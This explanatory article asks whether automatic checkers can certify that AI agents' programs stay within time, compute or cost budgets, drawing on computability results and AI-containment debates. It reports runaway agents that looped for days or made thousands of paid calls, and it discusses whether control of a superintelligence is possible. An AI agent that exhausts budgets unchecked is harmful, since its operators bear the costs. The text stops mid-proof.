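# Can a checker certify that an AI agent's program stays within a compute or time budget?

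## Budgets, programs and what a checker is asked

A budget is a stated upper limit on a resource a program may use, such as steps, seconds, memory, tokens (the word fragments by which AI providers meter text) or money. Engineers often need to know before a program runs whether it will stay within its budget. Results in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, restrict how far any automatic method can determine this. The restriction matters for AI agents because they write and run their own programs, often without anyone reading the code first.

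Suppose an agent writes a short Python script to remove duplicate entries from a customer file and asks to run it on a server where the operator allows two minutes per command. The simplest policy is to start the script and kill it if it is still running after two minutes. Coding agents already work this way. Unofficial documentation on Mintlify gives two minutes as the default for shell commands in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the sample configuration in Anthropic's *Environment variables* sets the default to five. The alternative is to read the script beforehand and let it start only if it will finish in time. A checker is a program that examines another program in this way, without running it on live inputs, and accepts or rejects it. A certificate is the evidence on which the checker accepts a program, provided that someone can verify that evidence before the run.

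Agents that run without a limit can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an incident from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop lasted eleven days and led to a $47,000 bill. The system had no stop condition, budget or live cost monitoring. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a faster case, reported by the security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent at a financial-services company repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted null value in a ledger. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. With a $50,000 total, that is roughly $3 a call.

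If the clarification loop spent money at an even rate, it cost about $4,300 a day, so a limit of one day's running time would have prevented most of the loss. The same limit would not have stopped the ledger agent, which spent its $50,000 within the first hour, but a dollar limit would have stopped both.

### The parts of an agent's program

The script in the example is only one of the programs involved. An agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a model alone has no lasting loop of action. The model becomes an agent only when other software, called the harness, supplies memory between calls and tools to act with. The harness sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply requests, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again.

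*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the text the model sees, and control mechanisms, which include limits. The tools listed in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are function calls, shell commands, browser actions, file operations and starting other agents, which can each have their own loop.

The line of code that ends the loop is the most important one for bounding the running time. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, each pass assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and sends the output either to a tool or to final delivery. The loop ends when the output goes to final delivery, so it is a `while` loop whose exit condition depends on the output of a very complicated function. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes determining when execution may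 stop part of the harness's job. It treats a single model call with no outside action as the smallest case of an agent, and in that case it is clear from the code that there is only one pass.

These parts are also created at different times. The harness exists before the agent starts, so a checker has time to read it. The model writes each script during the run, so a checker can read it only between writing and execution. For a script, "before the run" therefore means before that script executes, not before the agent starts. A tool may run on another company's machines, where the checker cannot read its code at all.

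### Turing machines and steps

Whether a script takes too long depends on what counts as a step. A cost model is a rule for how much of the budget each operation uses. Theorists usually start from the Turing machine, which has a very simple cost model. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. For every combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the reading head, and the next state. Each use of the table counts as one step, and the machine halts when it enters a designated halting state.

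A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the limits were left out so that no function would count as uncomputable merely because a machine ran out of either. The basic theory of computability therefore excludes budgets by design, and we have to add them back.

The theorems about running time use two versions of the machine, which Gajser (2013) defines in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*. A one-tape machine has a single tape for both the input and its working. A multi-tape machine has a read-only input tape and separate tapes for work. The two can solve exactly the same problems, but not equally fast. For example, to decide whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards, a multi-tape machine can copy the string (*n* steps), move one head back to the start (*n* steps) and compare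 the copies while the heads travel in opposite directions (*n* steps), about 3*n* steps in all. The obvious one-tape method carries symbols from one end of the string to the other, one pair at a time, and needs about *n*²/4 steps. For 1,000 symbols, that is 3,000 steps against 250,000, so a budget of 10,000 steps is enough for the first machine but not the second, although they compute the same answer.

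Gajser uses the standard definition of running time, in which a machine runs in time T(*n*) if, for each *n*, it makes at most T(*n*) steps on every input of length *n*. A single input on which the machine exceeds T(*n*) steps is enough to refute a claim that it runs in that time.

Results about Turing machines apply to Python scripts because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. If no Turing machine can answer a question about programs, no program in an ordinary language can answer it either. However, exact step counts do not carry over, as the string example shows.

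### Decidable questions and the halting problem

A yes-or-no question about programs is a family of questions, one for each program. It is decidable if a single algorithm gives the correct answer in finite time in every case. The newsletter *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives the example of whether a given number is the sum of two primes. An algorithm can try every pair of primes below the number until it finds a pair that works or runs out of pairs.

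Some questions are only semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm always answers "yes" when that is correct but may run forever when the correct answer is "no". Whether a program ever halts is one of these questions. If we run the program and it stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still running after a week, it may or may not stop later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts when it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether that machine would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

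The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. No algorithm can do this. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. We could then write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* as input and uses D to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. If D answers yes, *q* loops forever; if D answers no, *q* halts. When *q* is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if D answers that it halts, and halts if D answers that it loops forever. D is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

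Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the usual self-referential argument there. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and ideally never stop. He did prove that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, and this problem and the halting problem can each be translated into the other. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

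Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. A reduction is a mechanical translation that turns every case of the known problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. An algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one too, so no such algorithm can exist. Gajser's example shows that halting is undecidable even for programs that start with an empty input. For any program H and input *h*, we can build a program that first writes *h* on its blank tape and then does what H does. In Python, this amounts to pasting the data into the script as a constant. The new program halts on the empty input exactly when H halts on *h*, so an algorithm that decided halting on the empty input would also decide halting in general, which is impossible. The translation always finishes because it only edits text and never runs H. Translating the new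 problem into the halting problem instead would not show that the new problem is undecidable.

The undecidability of the halting problem means that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. One can still tell for many programs without running them, and there are whole classes of programs that always halt. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* argues against the common reading that one must run a program to find out whether it halts.

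### Checkers and monitors

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that can exceed its budget, and complete if it accepts every program that stays within its budget. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A checker that has both properties and always finishes decides the question. Where a budget question is undecidable, every checker must therefore accept some programs that can exceed their budget, reject some that stay within it, or fail to answer in some cases.

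When a checker decides which scripts may run on a server, soundness is usually the property to keep, because wrongly accepting a script can harm whatever the budget was meant to protect. After a wrong rejection, the agent has to try again, perhaps with a simpler script whose running time is easier to see. The practical measure of a sound checker is then how many scripts it rejects that would have stayed within budget.

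The two-minute timeout is a monitor, not a checker. While the program runs, a monitor measures what it has used and stops it at the limit. A monitor doesn't make predictions or require any understanding of the program, so it works even on code that nobody can read. According to Ye and Tan, all eight of the major agent frameworks they compared have timeouts and limits on the number of passes through the loop. In their own scheme, the harness tracks several budgets at once, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5, and ends the work when any one of them runs out.

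Monitoring stops a program only after it has used up its budget, possibly in the middle of the job. If the timeout kills the customer script while it is rewriting the file, the operator has kept to the budget but may have half a file. Acceptance by a sound checker also guarantees that the program will finish, since a program that stays within a time budget on its own must finish on its own. A clock is an intermediate option. It is a step counter attached to the program itself that stops it when the budget runs out.

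### Four budget questions

"Does this program stay within its budget?" can mean at least four different things, depending on how many inputs the claim covers and whether the limit is fixed or growing. A fixed limit is the same number for every input, while a growing limit T(*n*) depends on the input length *n*.

| Question | Inputs covered | Limit | For the customer script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One given input | Fixed | Does it finish within a billion steps on today's file? |
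| 2 | All inputs | Fixed | Does it finish within a billion steps on every file? |
| 3 | All inputs | A given growing limit T(*n*) | Does it finish within *n*² steps on every file of *n* entries? |
| 4 | All inputs | Some limit of a given kind | Is there any polynomial in *n* that bounds its steps on every file? |

The same script can get different answers to these questions. Suppose the agent wrote the most obvious script, which compares each pair of entries once, and each comparison counts as one step. A file of *n* entries then takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps. Today's file of 40,000 entries needs just under 800 million steps, so the answer to question 1 is yes. A file of 50,000 entries needs about 1.25 billion, so the answer to question 2 is no. The answer to question 3 depends on which T(*n*) the operator names, because the script stays within a limit of *n*² on every file but exceeds a limit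 of 100*n* on files of 202 or more entries. The answer to question 4 is yes, because *n*² is a polynomial.

That last yes is the least useful to whoever pays for the compute, because it guarantees only that some polynomial bounds the running time, and that polynomial could be *n*¹⁰⁰. Gajser therefore defines separate problems for an explicitly given T(*n*) and for a whole class of functions, such as the constants, the polynomials or the exponentials.

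The phrase "all inputs" is harder to apply to agents. A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape when it starts, whereas an agent receives web pages, database records and error messages as it runs. Agents fit the scheme if every reply from outside counts as part of the input, but "all inputs" then includes every reply that any tool might give, including the corrupted null value in the ledger.

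A person can work out all four answers for the customer script because its loops are simple. A checker needs a method that works for programs it has never seen, and the four questions differ in whether such a method exists. Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs compute, does not settle all four, though people often cite it as if it did.

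## What Rice's theorem says, and why running time needs its own theorems

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs compute, regardless of how they do it. Every program computes a partial function, whose value is the program's output on inputs where the program halts and is undefined on all others. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on this function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. "Removes every duplicate from every customer file" and "halts on every input" are both extensional. A property is intensional if it depends on how the program computes. Some authors call the two kinds semantic and syntactic.

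The theorem states that every extensional property is undecidable, except the trivial ones, which all programs have or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, a reduction from the halting problem. For the customer file, the proof starts with any program H and input *h* and builds a new program from them. When the new program receives a file, it first runs H on *h* and ignores the result, then runs a script that removes duplicates correctly. If H halts on *h*, the new program removes duplicates from every file after a delay. If H runs forever, the new program never gets to the file. An algorithm that could pick out the programs that remove duplicates would therefore decide whether H halts on *h*, which no algorithm can do for every H and *h*.

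The proof uses only the facts that some program has the property and that programs that never halt lack it. If they have it instead, we apply the same argument to the property's negation, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

### The same function at different speeds

Suppose two programs both report whether a string of *n* symbols contains the letter x. The first reads the string once, in *n* steps. The second counts down from 2ⁿ before it starts reading. For a string of 20 symbols, a limit of *n*² steps is 400 steps, and the second program takes more than a million. "Runs within *n*² steps" is therefore true of the first program and false of the second, even though they compute the same function. This means the property is not extensional, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

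*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) proves that no property that includes a time limit can be extensional, unless no program has it. Adding enough useless loops to a program that has the property makes it exceed the limit, so it loses the property even though it still computes the same function.

Rice's theorem does apply to the similar question of whether *some* program computes the same function within the limit. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, point out that the usual complexity classes are sets of functions, so membership in them is extensional. That question is of little use to a server's operator, because the answer for a very slow sorting program would be "yes" as long as a fast way to sort exists.

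An intensional property can be decidable or undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita's example of a decidable one is having at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting. Suppose we apply Rice's construction to running time, so that the new program runs H on *h* and then a fast script. If H halts after a million steps, the new program takes more than a million steps on every file, so it exceeds a limit of *n*² on all files of up to 1,000 entries even though H halts. We therefore could not tell from a "no" whether H halts, so the reduction fails.

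The construction does work if a fixed delay makes no difference. A running time is O(*n* log *n*) if, on all sufficiently long inputs, it stays below some constant multiple of *n* log *n*. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, has this running time. Running H on *h* takes the same number of steps whatever the file contains, so a program that runs H on *h* and then merge-sorts the file runs in O(*n* log *n*) if H halts on *h*, and never finishes otherwise. Whether a program runs in O(*n* log *n*) is therefore undecidable. This is a case of question 4, whether some limit of a given kind holds. Question 3, with an exact *T*(*n*), needs other constructions, and Gajser's answer to it depends on *T*(*n*) and on the number of tapes.

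### Blum's axioms

In 1967, Manuel Blum proposed two axioms that define a measure of computing resources. The notation Φₐ(*x*) means the amount of the resource that program *a* uses on input *x*.

1. Φₐ(*x*) has a value exactly when *a* halts on *x*.
2. Given *a*, *x* and a number *m*, it is decidable whether Φₐ(*x*) = *m*.

Counting steps satisfies both. We can check whether *a* uses exactly *m* steps on *x* by running it for *m* steps and seeing whether it halts on the last one. Memory satisfies them too, though less obviously. A program confined to *m* cells of tape has only finitely many configurations, so it eventually halts, uses another cell or repeats a configuration. If it repeats a configuration, it will loop forever.

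By the second axiom, a checker can decide question 1, whether a program stays within a fixed limit on one given input, by trying every value of *m* up to the limit. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the checker never has to wait longer than the limit. Claims about every input are harder to check. A search through the inputs will eventually find one on which the program exceeds a known limit T(*n*), if one exists, but if the program always stays within the limit, the search never ends.

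Some quantities that look like resources are not measures in Blum's sense, because they have a value even if the program runs forever. Baldan and colleagues mention the number of different variables a program accesses. Fees for outside services are another example, since a program that makes one $5 call and then loops forever at no charge has cost $5.

### Theorems about growth rates

Andrea Asperti published the first version of Rice's theorem for running time in 2008. Asperti treats two programs as equivalent if they compute the same function and, on long inputs, each takes at most a constant multiple of the other's running time. A complexity clique is a set of programs that contains every equivalent of each of its members. The programs that sort correctly in time proportional to *n* log *n* form a clique, but those that sort correctly within *n*² steps do not, because a program in that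 set has equivalents that are ten times slower and exceed the limit. Under some assumptions about the machine model, every clique is undecidable except the empty one and the set of all programs.

In 2019, Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen showed that a set of programs is undecidable, even if it isn't closed in this way, when it contains every program equivalent to some program *a* and no program equivalent to some other program *b*. They express this condition through the notion of partial extensionality. For example, the set of programs that halt when given their own text is not extensional, since two programs can compute the same function and have different texts. But it contains every program that always halts and no program that never halts, so it is undecidable. For other kinds of equivalence, such as equal growth rates, their theorem requires a mechanical way of building programs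 that behave like *a* or like *b* depending on the result of some other computation.

Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang combined the two ideas in 2021 and published the full proofs in 2022 (*Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*). For running time, their theorem implies that no decidable set contains every program with one growth rate and excludes every program with another. Their example uses merge sort and insertion sort, a simpler method that takes time proportional to *n*². The set of programs that run in O(*n* log *n*) contains every program whose running time grows like merge sort's and none whose running time grows like insertion sort's, so it is undecidable. According to the paper, any other function could replace *n* log *n*.

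This result is stronger than the reduction from halting above, which relied on programs that never finish. Even if an operator already knows that a script always halts and that its running time grows either like *n* log *n* or like *n*², no checker can correctly determine which one it is for every such script.

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell the two growth rates apart. We write a program that contains both sorting methods and a copy of the checker. Using a standard programming technique, the program reconstructs its own text and runs the checker on it. If the checker answers *n* log *n*, the program sorts its input by insertion sort, and if the checker answers *n*², the program uses merge sort. The check takes the same time for every input, so it doesn't affect the growth rate, and the checker is wrong in both cases.

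The general theorem assumes two things. The first is that we can fix part of a program's input in advance, or have another program compute it, without changing the growth rate of the running time. The second, which is more restrictive, is that the machine model has a fair universal program. A universal program is an interpreter that takes the text of any program and an input, and imitates the program on that input. It is fair if the imitation's running time always grows at the same rate as the original's. The imitation may be slower by a constant factor, which can differ between programs.

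Baldan and colleagues use the interpreter to prove an intermediate result, that every mechanical transformation of programs leaves the growth rate of at least one program unchanged. (So no optimiser can improve the growth rate of every program.) The proof runs the transformed program inside the interpreter, so it would fail if the interpreter turned *n* log *n* into *n* (log *n*)².

One-tape machines are believed to have a fair universal program. The interpreter can carry the imitated program's text along the tape next to the reading head, so each imitated step takes a fixed amount of time for any given program. Baldan and colleagues call this folklore and know of no proof to cite. Multi-tape machines seem to lack a fair universal program. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but must imitate machines with more, and the standard two-tape method multiplies the running time by a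 logarithmic factor.

However, the question can remain undecidable even without a fair interpreter. A second version of the theorem drops the interpreter and instead requires that growth rates stay the same when we add an unused variable or an if-statement that chooses between two programs. The self-checking sorter shows why this can be enough, since it already contains both sorting methods and only has to choose between them.

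### How a checker must err

No checker is right about every program, so in practice it matters which mistakes a checker makes. Baldan and colleagues study over-approximations, which are sets that contain all the programs of interest and possibly others. They show that every decidable over-approximation contains infinitely many false positives, including programs of every growth rate. A checker that accepts all programs that run in O(*n* log *n*) time therefore also accepts some that take time *n*², some that take exponential time and some that never halt.

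A sound checker errs in the other direction, by wrongly rejecting some programs that are within budget. It must reject every over-budget program, so the set of programs it rejects is an over-approximation of the over-budget ones, and the good programs in that set are its false positives. A sound checker for O(*n* log *n*) must reject infinitely many constant-time programs and infinitely many linear-time ones. If it rejected only finitely many linear-time programs, we could list them as exceptions and get a sound checker that accepts every linear-time program, which the theorem rules out. We therefore can't infer anything certain about a program's speed from a rejection alone.

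These results do not measure how often a checker makes mistakes on the programs people write. The proofs use unusual programs, such as the sorter that runs the checker on its own code. A checker that rejects one merge sort may also accept another that does the same job equally fast.

### Rice's theorem in arguments about AI

The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety concerns harm, not budgets. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no algorithm can decide whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. They construct a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then executes a harmful routine. Running T is harmless, so the program does harm exactly when T halts on I, and an algorithm that could predict harm would solve the halting problem. They extend this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run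 any program on any input.

The same construction works for some budgets. Suppose we replace the harmful routine with a $10 call to an outside service, and nothing else costs money. Whether the program stays within $5 is then undecidable, even for a single known input. The construction fails for a budget measured in steps, because Blum's second axiom makes the question decidable. If the operator charges a minimum price for every step, the dollar question becomes decidable too, because $5 then covers a limited number of steps.

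Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem to argue that we could not even recognise a superintelligent machine. They state the theorem for any non-trivial property, omitting the condition that the property be extensional. Without that condition the theorem is false, as the example of counting states shows. Fox objects that intelligence probably depends on speed, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer. If so, intelligence is not extensional and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox concludes that whether intelligence is decidable remains an open question. The objection does not affect the argument about harm, which is a direct reduction from the halting problem.

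*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, raises a different objection, that undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers can often verify particular ones or write them so that verification is easy. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The point about particular programs is correct, and it fits an agent's harness well, since engineers write the harness once and can keep its loops simple. The suggestion about subroutines fits coding agents less well, because their job is to write and run new programs.

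Three papers from 2026 draw broader conclusions. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) concludes that no procedure for verifying that an AI system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. Aligned here means roughly that the system behaves as intended on all inputs, and tractable means that the procedure finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. For systems that can carry out any computation, the result follows from Rice's theorem. For ordinary neural networks without loops, it follows because verifying their properties is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, fall under the result for ordinary networks.

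In a separate proof, Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs and so must miss something. The paper's example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answer on every input outside the gap between those numbers, so tests that miss the gap cannot distinguish them. But a checker that reads the program can look up the threshold. The argument shows a limit of testing, whereas a checker that reads code can establish facts about all inputs at once, as with the number of comparisons in the customer script.

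Gumbau Mezquita makes the strongest case, because the paper also addresses the objection that real computers are finite. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many configurations, so a checker can in principle examine them all. Gumbau Mezquita responds that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, undecidability returns when a claim has to hold for finite systems of every size. For example, a checker can decide whether a script finishes with 64 gigabytes of memory, but deciding whether some amount of memory is enough for it to finish is the halting problem again. Even for a single finite system, verification can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper also shows that no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive when a system modifies itself. This is less serious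 for an agent's scripts, since a checker can examine each new version before it runs.

These arguments assume that alignment is extensional, and both papers define it that way. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), written at the company Mashin, extends the approach to an agent's actions, such as sending messages or changing a database. McCann counts the record of these actions as part of the program's output, which makes "complies with the policy" an extensional property and hence undecidable. Counting the number of steps as output would not extend Rice's proof to running time in the same way. The proof depends on running H first without affecting the property in question, and running H uses steps even if it sends no messages.

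All three papers allow for a checker that is sound and fast but rejects some good programs. Agarwal cites existing tools that verify neural networks over limited ranges of inputs in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita discusses requiring an agent to attach a proof of safety to each action, which keeps the check fast but blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. McCann proposes either restricting the programming language or having programs submit each action as a structured request, which a gate can approve or refuse without analysing the program. Such a gate could enforce the $5 budget by refusing the $10 call, even if no one could predict that the program would make it.

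## Time limits that grow with the input: what can and cannot be decided

Question 3 is whether a program stays within a given limit that grows with the input, such as *n*² + 1 steps, on every input. For multi-tape machines, Gajser proved that no checker can answer this correctly in every case, unless the limit is so low that a machine cannot read all of its input. The proof is a reduction from the undecidable problem of whether a machine H halts when it starts on an empty tape.

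### A machine that uses its input as a clock

From H, we build a multi-tape machine M that uses its input only to count steps. Given an input of *n* symbols, M works as follows:

1. It moves one head along the input tape, one cell per step. It takes *n* + 1 steps to read all *n* symbols and the blank cell after them.
2. During each of those steps, it also carries out one step of H on its other tapes, which start out empty.
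3. If H has not halted by the time the count is finished, M halts.
4. If H halts earlier, M goes into an infinite loop.

If H never halts, M takes exactly *n* + 1 steps on every input. If H halts after *s* steps, M runs forever on every input of *s* or more symbols. A checker that could decide whether M keeps to *n* + 1 steps on every input could therefore also decide whether H halts. No program can do that for every H, so no such checker can exist.

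The same M works for any higher limit, because a machine that runs forever exceeds all of them. Raising a budget from *n* + 1 steps to 2ⁿ therefore does not make it possible to check in general whether a program stays within the budget.

Suppose H halts after exactly a billion steps. M then passes every test on inputs of fewer than a billion symbols, finishing in *n* + 1 steps, but never finishes on any longer input. A server could easily receive a file of a billion symbols, which is about a gigabyte of plain text, but few people would include one in a test suite.

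Gajser's full theorem states that the question is undecidable for multi-tape machines exactly when T(*n*) is at least *n* + 1 for every *n*. If the limit falls below *n* + 1 for some *n*, the question is decidable. For example, a limit of *n*/2 + 10 steps allows 20 steps on inputs of 20 symbols, so a machine that obeys the limit never reads a 21st symbol. Its behaviour on a longer input depends only on the first 20 symbols, so a checker can try all inputs of up to 20 symbols. The same reasoning applies to every fixed limit, since some inputs are longer than the limit.

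A small change to a limit can affect whether compliance is decidable. Whether a machine always halts within *n*² steps on inputs of length *n* is decidable, but only because the answer is always "no". The limit allows no steps on the empty input, where every machine takes at least one. A limit of *n*² + 1 allows that step, and the question becomes undecidable.

The proof relies on a multi-tape machine's ability to keep a counter while it does unrelated work. Programs in ordinary languages can do the same. A Python script, for example, can keep a counter in one variable while it works with others. We should therefore expect no general method for checking whether programs in such languages stay within a time limit, for any limit that leaves enough time to read the input and do some work along the way.

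### One-tape machines and the *n* log *n* threshold

A one-tape machine has to keep the count and H's data on the same tape, and its head has to travel between them. Gajser (2016), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Turing Machines*, explains the one-tape result by noting that such a machine needs time proportional to *n* log *n* to count steps while it simulates another machine.

The constructed machine first replaces its input with a row of marks. Its head then sweeps back and forth across the whole row. On each sweep it erases, say, nine out of every ten remaining marks and carries out at most one of H's steps in a small area reserved for H. It carries out at least one of H's steps in every two sweeps. If the marks run out first, the machine halts. If H halts first, the machine loops forever. A row of *n* marks lasts for about log₁₀ *n* sweeps of about *n* steps each, so the total time for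 the sweeps is proportional to *n* log *n*. Preparing the tape takes a similar amount of time.

It follows that the question is undecidable for one-tape machines whenever T(*n*) grows at least as fast as *n* log *n* and is never below *n* + 1. The theorem holds because "every input" includes inputs too long to exist physically. In practice, the clock lets the machine run very few steps of H, at most about six on an input of a million symbols. If H halts after 1,000 steps, the built machine first exceeds its limit on an input of more than 10⁹⁹⁹ symbols, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

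Gajser proved, however, that a checker can decide whether a one-tape machine stays within a time limit T(*n*) if T(*n*) grows more slowly than *n* log *n*. T(*n*) must also be well-behaved in a technical sense, as ordinary formulas such as 3*n* + 2 and *n*² are, and a program must be able to compute how far it falls behind *n* log *n*. The limit (*n* + 1)√log(*n* + 2) meets these conditions, as does every limit *cn* + *d* with known whole numbers *c* and *d*.

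### Crossing sequences

The proof uses crossing sequences, a tool from the 1960s. The crossing sequence at the boundary between two neighbouring tape cells lists, in order, the machine's internal state each time the head crosses that boundary. If the head crosses three times, in states 4, 7 and 2, the crossing sequence is 4, 7, 2.

The machine carries only its state across a boundary, because all its other data stays on the tape. If the same crossing sequence occurs at two boundaries within one input, we can delete the symbols between them and join the remaining parts. The machine will behave on those parts exactly as before, because it crosses the join in the same states and in the same order. For the same reason, we can insert extra copies of the deleted piece.

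If crossing sequences are short, some must repeat on a long input. A machine with ten states has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 possible crossing sequences of length three or less. If it crosses each boundary at most three times, at least two boundaries must have the same sequence on any input of more than 1,112 symbols.

This makes linear limits checkable. The head crosses one boundary at each step, so the running time is the sum of the lengths of all the crossing sequences, and we can work out how many steps the machine takes on each piece of the input. Suppose the limit is 2*n* + 100 and the machine takes 41 steps on a repeatable piece of 20 symbols. Each extra copy adds 41 steps to the running time but only 40 to the limit, so with enough copies the machine will exceed it. If every repeatable piece takes at most two steps per symbol, inserting pieces can never push the machine over the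 limit. Every long input is a short input with repeatable pieces inserted, so the checker needs to examine only short inputs and short pieces.

How short they are depends on the machine. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn + D* (Gajser, 2013) gives the lengths in a result called the compactness theorem. For a machine with *q* states and a limit of *cn* + *d*, it is enough to check inputs of up to *d* + 8*q*ᶜ symbols and pieces of up to *d* + 12*q*ᶜ symbols. With ten states and the limit 2*n* + 100, these lengths are 900 and 1,300. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 10²⁷¹ inputs of length 900, so a checker could not try them one at a time.

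Better methods exist, but probably none is fast. For any fixed *c* of at least 2 and *d* of at least 1, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no method can solve it in time polynomial in *q* unless P = NP. The paper opens with a 50-state machine and a limit of 100*n* + 1, for which the compactness theorem requires checking inputs of up to about 6 × 10¹⁷⁰ symbols. It also proves that no method can confirm this limit in time proportional to *q*²⁴, even if the method can make lucky guesses. Knowing that the problem is decidable is therefore weak assurance for someone who has to approve programs every few seconds.

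### Why everything below the threshold is linear

The argument so far has assumed that crossing sequences are short, and a time limit that grows more slowly than *n* log *n* forces them to be short on average. Dividing the running time among roughly *n* boundaries gives an average length that grows more slowly than log *n*. A machine with *q* states has only about *q*ᵏ different sequences of length up to *k*. If *k* is a small enough fraction of log *n*, there are far fewer possible sequences than boundaries, so some boundaries must share a sequence.

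Suppose that some inputs produce a crossing sequence longer than a suitably chosen constant *b*, and take the shortest such input. On this input, at least four boundaries have the same short sequence. We can choose two of these four that do not have the long sequence between them. Cutting out the symbols between those two boundaries gives a shorter input that still produces the long sequence. This contradicts our choice of the shortest input, so no crossing sequence is longer than *b*.

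A machine that crosses each boundary at most *b* times runs in linear time, because it can also visit only a constant number of cells outside the input. So a one-tape machine that stays within (*n* + 1)√log(*n* + 2) steps also stays within some linear limit, as does any one-tape machine whose running time grows more slowly than *n* log *n*.

Such machines can also recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and remembers only its current state. It can do the same job as one of these machines because there are only finitely many crossing sequences to keep track of. The strings that contain the letter x form a regular language, but the strings that read the same backwards do not. The customer files that contain the same entry twice don't form one either, if entries can have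 any length. Removing duplicates on one tape therefore already falls outside the range where growing time limits can be checked.

Juris Hartmanis and Boris Trakhtenbrot independently proved the result about regular languages in the 1960s. Their result shows that a bound *b* exists, but a checker also needs to know its value, which Gajser obtains from a 1985 proof by Kojiro Kobayashi. Pighizzini (2009), in *Nondeterministic One-Tape Off-Line Turing Machines and Their Time Complexity*, showed that *n* log *n* remains the minimum for recognising a non-regular language even if the machine can choose between several next steps, provided the time measure covers all accepting runs.

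The constants in the limit have to be part of the question. A checker can decide whether a one-tape machine keeps to 100*n* + 1 steps, but not whether it keeps to *some* linear limit. The second question is a case of question 4, which Gajser showed is undecidable on any number of tapes for every class of limits that contains arbitrarily large constants. The linear, polynomial and exponential limits each form such a class.

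### Programs that are known to halt

Programmers often know that their programs halt and want to know only how quickly. Even then, the general question of whether a program keeps to its time limit is undecidable. The machine M in the first proof either keeps to its limit or runs forever, but we can replace its infinite loop with a count that goes just past the limit. M then always halts, and it still exceeds the limit exactly when H halts.

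Knowing that a program runs in polynomial time is not enough either. On a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists, Sidles, in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, asked whether an algorithm can determine, for a program that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time and a given *k*, whether its running time is O(*n*ᵏ). Emanuele Viola proved that no algorithm can. The proof again starts from a machine H and builds a new program, which on an input of length *n* does two things:

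1. It simulates H for *n* steps.
2. If H halted during that time, it idles for *n*² steps and stops. Otherwise it idles for *n*³ steps and stops.

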